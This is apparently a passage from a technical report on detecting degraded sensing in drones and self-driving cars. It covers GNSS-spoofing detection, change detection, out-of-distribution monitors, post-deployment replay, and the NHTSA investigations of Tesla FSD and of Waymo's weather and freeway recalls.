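Even a sudden jump in spoofed GPS position may succeed if it lasts. According to ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe*, the autopilot's filter resets its position and speed to the GPS values after rejecting GPS for long enough, usually about seven seconds. This rule makes sense when the inertial estimate has drifted and GPS is right, but it also helps a spoofer who keeps sending the false signal until the reset.

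A better comparison uses a position that GNSS has never corrected. If a camera tracks the drone's position with an uncertainty of 2 m, the difference between the camera and GNSS positions grows by the full 0.5 m each second and reaches the 11.2 m limit after about 22 seconds. For a task that tolerates an error of 10 m, the alarm comes about two seconds late, so the operator would want a tighter limit or a better camera estimate. Comparisons between sensors still fail when one cause, such as thick fog, affects both in the same way.

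### Change detection over time

Monitors can also add up small discrepancies that mean little on their own. The cumulative sum test starts at zero and updates a total with each reading:

total = max(0, previous total + z − k)

Here z is the innovation in standard deviations and k is a small allowance that pulls the total back towards zero in normal operation. In the drift example, z averages 0.28. With k at 0.14, the total rises by an average of 0.14 a second during the attack. If the alarm threshold is 20, the test takes about two minutes to detect the drift, by which time the position is about 60 m off. At this threshold, the test also raises a false alarm every two or three hours. Lowering the threshold would speed up detection but cause more false alarms.

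Panda and Guo (2025), in *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing*, used a different signal to detect spoofing. In their simulation, a drone's learned controller included a network that estimated how well the rest of the flight would go. At each step, a Bayesian method calculated the probability of each possible time since these estimates last changed, and a high probability of a recent change triggered the alarm. Panda and Guo report better accuracy and fewer false alarms than conventional spoofing detectors, but they simulated only one pattern of attack, which shifted the GNSS position over 50 time steps. A storm or a new obstacle might also change the estimates and trigger a false alarm.

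*Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022) measured detection delays in a flight simulator, where software steered an aircraft along a runway using a camera. After the researchers knocked the camera out of position, their methods took an average of 19 to 25 time steps to raise an alert, and raised no alerts when nothing had changed. The paper notes that nobody can guarantee a detection time if the shift can take any form, because an adversary could choose one that the monitor can't detect.

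Change detection can miss degraded sensing that is present from the start of a journey. If a drone takes off inside a jammed area, or a car starts in fog, the monitor has no normal readings for comparison unless it has stored some from earlier trips. The monitor can also miss very short events, which may end before enough evidence has built up.

### Distance from the training data

A system can also measure how far an input lies from the training data and raise an alarm beyond a set distance. Sikar and Garcez (2024), in *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, propose that an autonomous system hand control to a person, or stop, once the shift passes such a limit.

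One study tested this approach in a toy driving simulator by making every pixel brighter or darker. The steering network coped with shifts of about 40 on a scale of 0 to 255, but became unsafe somewhere between 40 and 80. To detect these shifts, the study counted the pixels at each brightness level in a training image and a new image, then measured how much the counts overlapped, with 1 meaning identical. The system hands over control when the overlap falls below 0.40.

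In Sikar and Garcez's published sample of 20 image pairs, every image with a shift of 80 correctly fell below the threshold, but so did 14 of the 40 comparisons with a shift of only 40, which they treat as safe. Brightness counts also ignore where the pixels are, so a road image cut into squares and shuffled would still have an overlap of 1 with the original. A dark tunnel might trigger a handover even if the car could drive through it safely.

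Modern methods usually measure distance between a neural network's features, but these distances also track failure poorly. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tested whether such distances could predict when a lidar detector would miss a road user in the corridor up to 50 m ahead. The distance to the 50 nearest error-free training frames had an AUROC of 0.617, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. In Aher's camera tests, distance from clean images correlated at 0.60 with the detector's performance, compared with 0.95 for the health score. The distance measure did give a warning 0.19 severity units before the detector failed. The comparison favours the health score because its network had trained on the same kinds of artificial degradation.

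One reason for the weak results, as Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, is that such methods wrongly treat a large feature distance as proof that an input is unfamiliar. Another is that an unfamiliar input does not necessarily indicate a failure, as the earlier accelerometer example showed.

Detectors can also make the opposite error and miss an unfamiliar input. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, two standard measures of distance from the training data fail for networks trained on a single kind of data. Such a network keeps the features that separate its classes and suppresses most others, so an unfamiliar input that differs only in the suppressed features will appear close to the training data. The proof doesn't apply if the input also differs strongly in the features the network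 kept.

### Checks on the model's own outputs

The check that needs the least extra computation uses the confidence scores a detector already produces. However, a pedestrian the detector misses entirely may have no score. In Yatbaz and colleagues' tests, low confidence predicted missed objects worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.436. They suggest that frames with errors tend to contain more objects, and so are more likely to include one that the detector detects with high confidence.

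Yatbaz and colleagues had more success with a small network that monitored the detector's internal signals. Using four successive frames instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704. But to catch 95% of the frames with a missed object, it also had to flag 76% of the frames without one. Misses occurred in 15% of the test frames, so only about 18% of the alarms would be correct. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend using the monitor alongside other evidence, not as an alarm on its own. It predicted misses 1.5 seconds ahead almost as well as it detected current ones, perhaps partly because the detector was already missing some of those objects.

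Newer driving models produce an explanation as well as a path, and a monitor can check whether the explanation is stable. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) studies Nvidia's Alpamayo R1, a 10-billion-parameter model that uses camera images to plan the next 6.4 seconds of driving as 64 points. The model also writes a short reason for its plan, such as keeping its distance because a car is ahead.

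The study ran the model on 1,996 recorded driving scenarios, first with the original images and then with each of eight artificial perturbations, which gave 15,968 comparisons. The model's explanation changed in about a third of them. In those cases, the new path deviated from the original by an average of 21.8 m, 5.3 times the 4.1 m average when the explanation stayed the same. In one case, the explanation no longer mentioned the car ahead, and the stated reason for continuing was that nothing needed attention.

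Priyadershi and Frtunikj then treated any change in the explanation as an alarm and any deviation above 5 m as unsafe:

| Perturbation | Unsafe cases | Recall | False-alarm rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild noise | 18.8% | 78.7% | 4.1% | 0.873 |
| Moderate noise | 48.5% | 60.1% | 11.3% | 0.744 |
| Heavy noise | 61.0% | 62.4% | 18.9% | 0.717 |
| Severe noise | 70.6% | 63.3% | 27.1% | 0.681 |
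| Darkness | 51.7% | 63.5% | 12.8% | 0.754 |
| Excess brightness | 34.7% | 72.8% | 10.2% | 0.813 |
| Light fog (about 500 m visibility) | 18.1% | 76.5% | 3.7% | 0.864 |
| Heavy fog (about 100 m visibility) | 47.3% | 60.0% | 10.2% | 0.749 |

The alarm caught 79% of unsafe cases under mild noise but only 60% in heavy fog, where it matters more. The model's wording did not help identify unsafe cases either, because its descriptions of the lane ahead as clear were just as confident when the images were badly corrupted.

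The paper's formula for deviation appears to take the square root of the sum of the squared distances at all 64 points. A deviation of 21.8 m would then mean a typical gap of 21.8/√64, or 2.7 m, between matching points, and the 5 m limit would mean about 0.6 m. A different path also isn't necessarily a worse one. In heavy fog, nearly half the paths moved by more than the limit, but their average distance from the path the car actually drove rose only from 2.00 to 2.09 m.

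Across all eight conditions, 83% of the alarms were real, largely because 44% of the cases were unsafe. If only one case in 10,000 were unsafe, and the overall recall of 65% and false-alarm rate of 10% stayed the same, about one alarm in 1,600 would be real.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge the main limits of their study. The perturbations were synthetic, and the tests were open-loop, so errors couldn't build up as the car moved. A car couldn't use their method as a monitor, because the method compares each degraded image with a clean version of the same scene, which a car in fog doesn't have. They suggest comparing explanations from one moment to the next instead, but haven't tested this. The model also took 8 to 15 seconds per case, and a car at 30 m/s travels at least 240 m in that time.

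### Combining monitors

*Physical AI* concludes that no single method detects every failure, so a sensible design uses several. If five monitors each have a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per minute, and any one can trigger the fallback, they could raise up to 50 false alarms in 10,000 minutes, and only about 2% of the alarms would be real. Requiring two monitors to agree would remove most of the false alarms, but it would also miss a slow spoofing drift that only the camera comparison can detect. One compromise is to let any alarm slow the machine but require stronger evidence before it stops or lands.

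Monitors can fail too. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists outdated data, wrong thresholds, interrupted service and too many alerts among the causes. A monitor that has crashed raises no alarms, just like one that has found nothing wrong. Each monitor should therefore send a regular signal to confirm that it is working, and testers should stop that signal to see how the machine responds.

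### Guarantees under shift

Conformal prediction can set an alarm threshold with a guaranteed limit on the chance of missing an event. Suppose the invented drone operator runs a monitor on its 48 recorded jamming events and sorts the scores. If a new event comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the 49 places in the order. With the threshold at the second-lowest recorded score, the chance of missing the new event is at most 2 in 49, or about 4%. This limit applies however the monitor works, but it may not hold if the new event differs in kind from the recorded ones.

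*Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) tested similar thresholds on software that decides which possible power-grid failures are safe to skip. After conditions shifted, a fixed threshold exceeded the 15% limit on wrongly skipped cases on two of three test grids. A threshold that adapted to recent outcomes did better but still exceeded the limit on the same two grids. If the software gives dangerous cases its safest scores, no threshold can separate them from safe ones. Similarly, a threshold on signal quality would not detect spoofing if the receiver reported perfect signal quality while following the spoofer.

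Adaptive thresholds have two further problems in a car. Updating them requires feedback on which past decisions were wrong, and a car may never receive any after missing a pedestrian in fog. They also control only the long-run average error rate, so a monitor could meet a 5% limit overall while missing every case in one rare condition.

Weighting old data to match new conditions can restore a guarantee in theory, but it requires the P/Q ratio discussed earlier for enriched test sets, which engineers seldom know for a new environment. The system's own response can also change that ratio. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) considers a vehicle that uses such a guarantee to set its safety margin. The new margin changes how the vehicle drives, other road users react differently, and the data behind the guarantee no longer describe their behavior. The paper therefore looks for a margin at which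 this process stabilizes.

The power-grid paper uses a more direct method, calibrating on a fresh sample from the conditions in use. For the drone operator, that could mean 20 labelled events from a new valley. If the threshold is set at the lowest of the 20 scores, the chance of missing the next event from the same distribution is at most 1 in 21, or about 5%. This bound does not cover false alarms. If one of the 20 events had a score close to normal, the threshold would be so low that the alarm would sound on most ordinary flights.

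## Checking systems after deployment

An alarm threshold calibrated on 20 events from one valley stays valid only while the drone, its software and the valley's conditions stay much the same, which they seldom do for long. Waymo, for example, runs two generations of its driving system and opened in Denver in September 2026 while still testing in snow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). A fleet with four software releases a year, two sets of sensors, five cities and four seasons has 160 combinations. An approval test covers only a few of them, so the operator has to check the rest in use.

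### Logging, silent running and replay

An operator that logs only crashes can't calculate a failure rate. Three crashes in fog mean a rate of 1% if the fleet encountered fog 300 times, but 0.01% if it encountered fog 30,000 times. The operator should log every degraded-sensing event, including those that ended well, with its severity, the software version, the time of any alarm and the end state. It should also keep a random sample of ordinary driving, because the logging triggers will miss some events.

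Labelling an event when it happens takes much less work than labelling it later. In January 2026, Tesla still had 8,313 records to review by hand for one inquiry by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It could process about 300 a day, according to a memo from NHTSA (2026), so the backlog would take about 28 days to clear.

In silent running, also called shadow mode, a new version of the software receives live sensor data while the old version controls the machine. Suppose both versions meet the same 1,000 degraded events. Both warn in time in 900 events, neither does in 50, only the old version does in 10, and only the new version does in 40. If the versions were equally good, the new one would do better in about 25 of the 50 events on which they differ, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Its actual count of 40 is more than four standard deviations higher. If the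 versions had been tested on separate sets of 1,000 events, the same success rates would have differed by only about 2.6 standard deviations, because one set might be harder than the other.

Silent running puts nobody at extra risk, but it is an open-loop test, meaning the new version's outputs don't affect how the vehicle moves. If the old version slows down in fog, the new one is not tested in that fog at full speed. The method therefore suits monitors better than planners. Engineers can compare the time of a monitor's alarm with the recorded visibility, but they can't tell how a swerve that the planner chose would have ended.

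Replay on update means running each new version on the fleet's past events before release to check whether old failures have come back. This regression set should also include events that the old version handled well, since an update can cause new failures. Replay is also open-loop, so once the new version brakes or steers differently, the team has to continue the event in a simulator. Developers will tune the software until it passes the regression set, so the team still needs a result on the frozen test set.

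Replay doesn't exercise the real motors, brakes and radios. To test these, an operator can inject faults on a closed site after each hardware change or major software update. The hypothetical drone operator might disable both GNSS receivers in flight over its own field and time the alarm, the response and the landing. Repeating the same test every few months would also show whether ageing sensors have slowed the response.

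### Widening the permitted conditions in stages

An operator can allow harder conditions in stages. The drones might start with a visibility limit of 1,500 m, then move to 800 m and later 400 m. Before each step, the operator could require 60 independent events near the current limit without harm. By the rule of three, this bounds the chance of harm per event at 5%, with 95% confidence. The operator also needs a rule for returning to a stricter limit, which it should write before it has a commercial reason to interpret the results generously.

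Releasing an update to part of the fleet first limits the damage from a bad version, but it also slows detection. Suppose an update causes harm once in 10,000 hours of driving, and 10,000 cars each drive an hour a day. If the whole fleet had the update, it would cause harm about once a day. If only 100 cars had it, the first case would take 100 days on average. A trial in June would also miss problems that occur only in snow.

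Waymo's freeway service shows why an operator has to be able to reverse a step in deployment. Quartz (2026) reported that the company paused freeway rides in May 2026 to integrate what it called recent technical learnings into its software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed, describes cars that might enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. Waymo resumed freeway service from 25 June after a software remedy. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that California barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November after a series of incidents, including one in which three cars entered an active construction zone. Waymo then left freeways in every state. The same kind of failure had apparently returned within five months of a remedy, although the problem wasn't degraded sensing.

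### The investigation of Tesla in reduced visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but a human driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. In mid-2021 Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone, and introduced software to detect when the cameras' view had degraded.

On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether Tesla's FSD could detect poor visibility and respond properly to it. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes four crashes in which a Tesla entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury.

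On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. Electrek (2026) calls this the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. The number of crashes in the case had risen to nine, and the number of deaths was still one. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) defines the alleged defect as a failure to detect degraded visibility and warn the driver appropriately. In the crashes the agency had reviewed, the system didn't detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA also planned to analyse six more recent incidents.

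Tesla began working on an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed in the cars. When NHTSA upgraded its investigation, it didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

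The count may also omit some crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. Hill and Parkinson, in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (2026), found more deaths in federal filings, but redactions in those filings limit what the public can learn.

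On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asks how long FSD takes to recognise an obscured view, how soon it then alerts the driver, and which conditions it can't recognise at all. It requests the number of fog, glare and dust examples in the training, validation and test data, and the detection software's counts of correct and false alarms. It also asks why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. Another request covers material related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

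The answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including the details of individual crashes and the "Radar Saves Us" material (NHTSA, *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The case still appeared to be open in December. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 5 December 2026) describes it as under way and mentions neither a recall nor a closure, but the article is weak evidence because AI generated it from public information.

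Newsday reports that Tesla argues it has repeatedly told drivers that the system can't drive the car by itself and that they must be ready to intervene at all times. Tesla also says the technology has improved. According to NHTSA, the company said on an April 2025 earnings call that a method called direct photon counting eliminates the degradation from glare. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has defended removing radar, arguing that conflicting sensors confuse the system.

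The driver's legal duty to take over doesn't guarantee that this fallback works. If a car travelling at 30 m/s alerts the driver one second before impact, the driver has 30 m in which to notice the danger and act. In its first letter to Tesla, in 2024, NHTSA suggested that drivers might not know that they are responsible for choosing the conditions in which to use FSD. In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla whether various public statements are accurate, including Musk's claim that FSD "can operate in all conditions".

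Tesla's overall safety figures can't show how safe Full Self-Driving (FSD) is in poor visibility. Cars using FSD travelled 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions, compared with about 2.1 million for Teslas driven manually with active safety features, according to Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026). If poor visibility made up 1% of the miles and the collision rate there were ten times as high, the overall rate would be only 9% higher than if visibility made no difference.

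### What three crashes out of nine can show

The nine crashes belong in a regression set that Tesla runs on every update. But finding that the update would have affected three of the nine is weak evidence that it works, because with so few cases, the 95% interval for the share of such crashes it would affect runs from about 7% to 70%. The update could also affect a crash without preventing it, since an earlier alert may still come too late for the driver. And if developers used some of these crashes to design the update, those cases can't serve as an independent test of it.

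The result is equally weak evidence that the update is poor. In all nine cases the car crashed while running the old version, so they may be harder than most. Preventing a third of such crashes would be worthwhile, and better software might also prevent crashes that Tesla's records missed.

Replaying only past crashes also can't reveal new failures in situations the old version handled without crashing. Finding those requires replaying the uneventful encounters too. Suppose cars running the old version met poor visibility 10,000 times and crashed nine times. The new version prevents three of those crashes but causes a crash in 0.1% of the other 9,991 encounters, or about ten. Replaying the nine crashes would show an improvement, even though the total rose from 9 to about 16.

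Those exposures are also needed to judge the alerts. Suppose none of the nine drivers got a timely alert. If 90% of all drives in poor visibility lacked one, there would be a 39% chance that all nine crashes lacked one even if alerts made no difference. If only 10% of drives lacked one, that chance would be one in a billion, and the missing alerts would be strongly associated with the crashes.

NHTSA asked for mileage by month, vehicle model and driving mode, but not by visibility, so even a complete answer wouldn't give the number of exposures. Tesla could estimate that number from a random sample of drives, using a measure of visibility that doesn't depend on the detection software under investigation. Otherwise the count would leave out any fog the software missed.

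The count has to continue after a fix, as an earlier Tesla recall shows. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the safeguards against misuse of Autopilot, its older driver-assistance system. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into that remedy, citing crashes in cars that already had it, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. Tesla could tell from its records that the cars had received the update, but finding out whether it worked required data from their later driving.

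### Staying off the road in bad weather

Waymo decides when its driverless taxis run, so it can withdraw the whole fleet from conditions that the cars can't handle, whereas Tesla's drivers choose when to use Full Self-Driving (FSD).

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed. Cameras and lidar can detect the surface of muddy water without measuring its depth, so the car may have lacked information it needed. But it had detected enough to justify stopping, so the main failure was its response, whereas in the Tesla crashes detection was in doubt.

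Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. It applied an interim remedy on the day of the incident, changing the maps and excluding more weather conditions from the system's approved scope. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when NHTSA acknowledged the recall.

The remedy depended partly on knowing when a road might flood. On 20 May another empty taxi entered a flooded road in Atlanta and sat there for about an hour. Waymo said the roads had flooded before the National Weather Service issued any warning, watch or advisory, which are among the signals Waymo uses to prepare its fleet. The company stopped service in five cities, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*.

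Waymo paused service in San Francisco on 18 November only after several taxis had blocked flooded junctions, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Five days later, it paused service before the next storms arrived. Waymo wrote on its blog that operating responsibly "means knowing when to stay off the roads", according to the Los Angeles Times.

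Suspending service improves safety by reducing the event rate λ in the earlier risk formula, but it also removes data needed to estimate p, the chance that an event ends in harm. Suppose a fleet would meet 60 floods a year, and suspensions reduce that to six. If p stays the same, the risk falls by 90%. But six floods without harm give an upper bound on p of 39%, compared with 5% for 60. The remaining six are also the ones the forecasts missed, so they may be more sudden than usual, and p may be higher.

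Suspending service also affects comparisons with human drivers. If driverless taxis stay in their depots during storms while people keep driving, a fair comparison has to leave out human crashes from those hours. A log of cancelled trips would let others make this correction.

Events that a fleet encounters can lead directly to improvements. After the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo (2025) said it was updating its whole fleet to give the cars specific information about outages so that they could drive more decisively. To learn as much about weather it avoids, an operator has to collect data without passengers. It could send out trained drivers with the software running but not controlling the car, test on a flooded closed track, or record how rain affects the sensors of parked cars. It could then resume service in stages, starting with light rain and well-drained roads before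 allowing heavy rain and roads that flood.

### From a passed test suite to safe failure in use

A developer who argues that a system will fail safely in use because it passed the test suite relies on six premises, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Premise | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| 1. The suite contains the kinds of event that occur in use | Fleet logs, including the share of new events that match no test |
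| 2. The test events degrade sensing as real ones do | Results on real events and synthetic copies of them |
| 3. A pass means that nobody came to harm | Closed-loop tests that continue until the machine reaches a safe place or a person takes charge |
| 4. The system passed enough independent events | Number of events for each cause and severity |
| 5. The system in use matches the one that passed | Software and sensor records for each machine, with replay after every update |
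| 6. The people and services behind the fallback perform as they did in the tests | Takeover times, waits for remote help, and storms that forecasts missed |

A developer can satisfy the fourth premise before release for common events, but seldom for severe ones. The first premise remains provisional until the fleet has driven through a full year of weather. NHTSA's request for the number of fog, glare and dust examples in Tesla's data is a reasonable start, but the number of separate drives those examples come from matters more.

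The fifth premise needs checking car by car. If a developer tests an update but 20% of the fleet is still running the old version, the result doesn't apply to those cars. NHTSA was uncertain which Teslas had the new detection software, so it could not tell which cars a test of that software would apply to.

Developers may overlook the sixth most easily, because the fallback can depend on something outside the machine. A test driver who expects fog will probably take over faster than a commuter who has used FSD for months without trouble. A test of Waymo's weather controls in which the flood warning arrived on time would also have missed what happened in Atlanta.

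If an assessor is 95% confident in each of the argument's six premises and the doubts are independent, the chance that all six hold is about 74%. If any premise is false, the test result no longer supports the claim, though the system may still be safe.

Fleet logs can eventually support a safety claim more directly than tests with synthetic fog. If a fleet has gone through 300 independent severe events without harm, the operator can put an upper bound of 1% on the chance of harm in such an event without having to show that its synthetic fog was realistic. After an update, the operator can replay the 300 events to look for new failures, but it needs new events in service before it can make the same claim for the new version.
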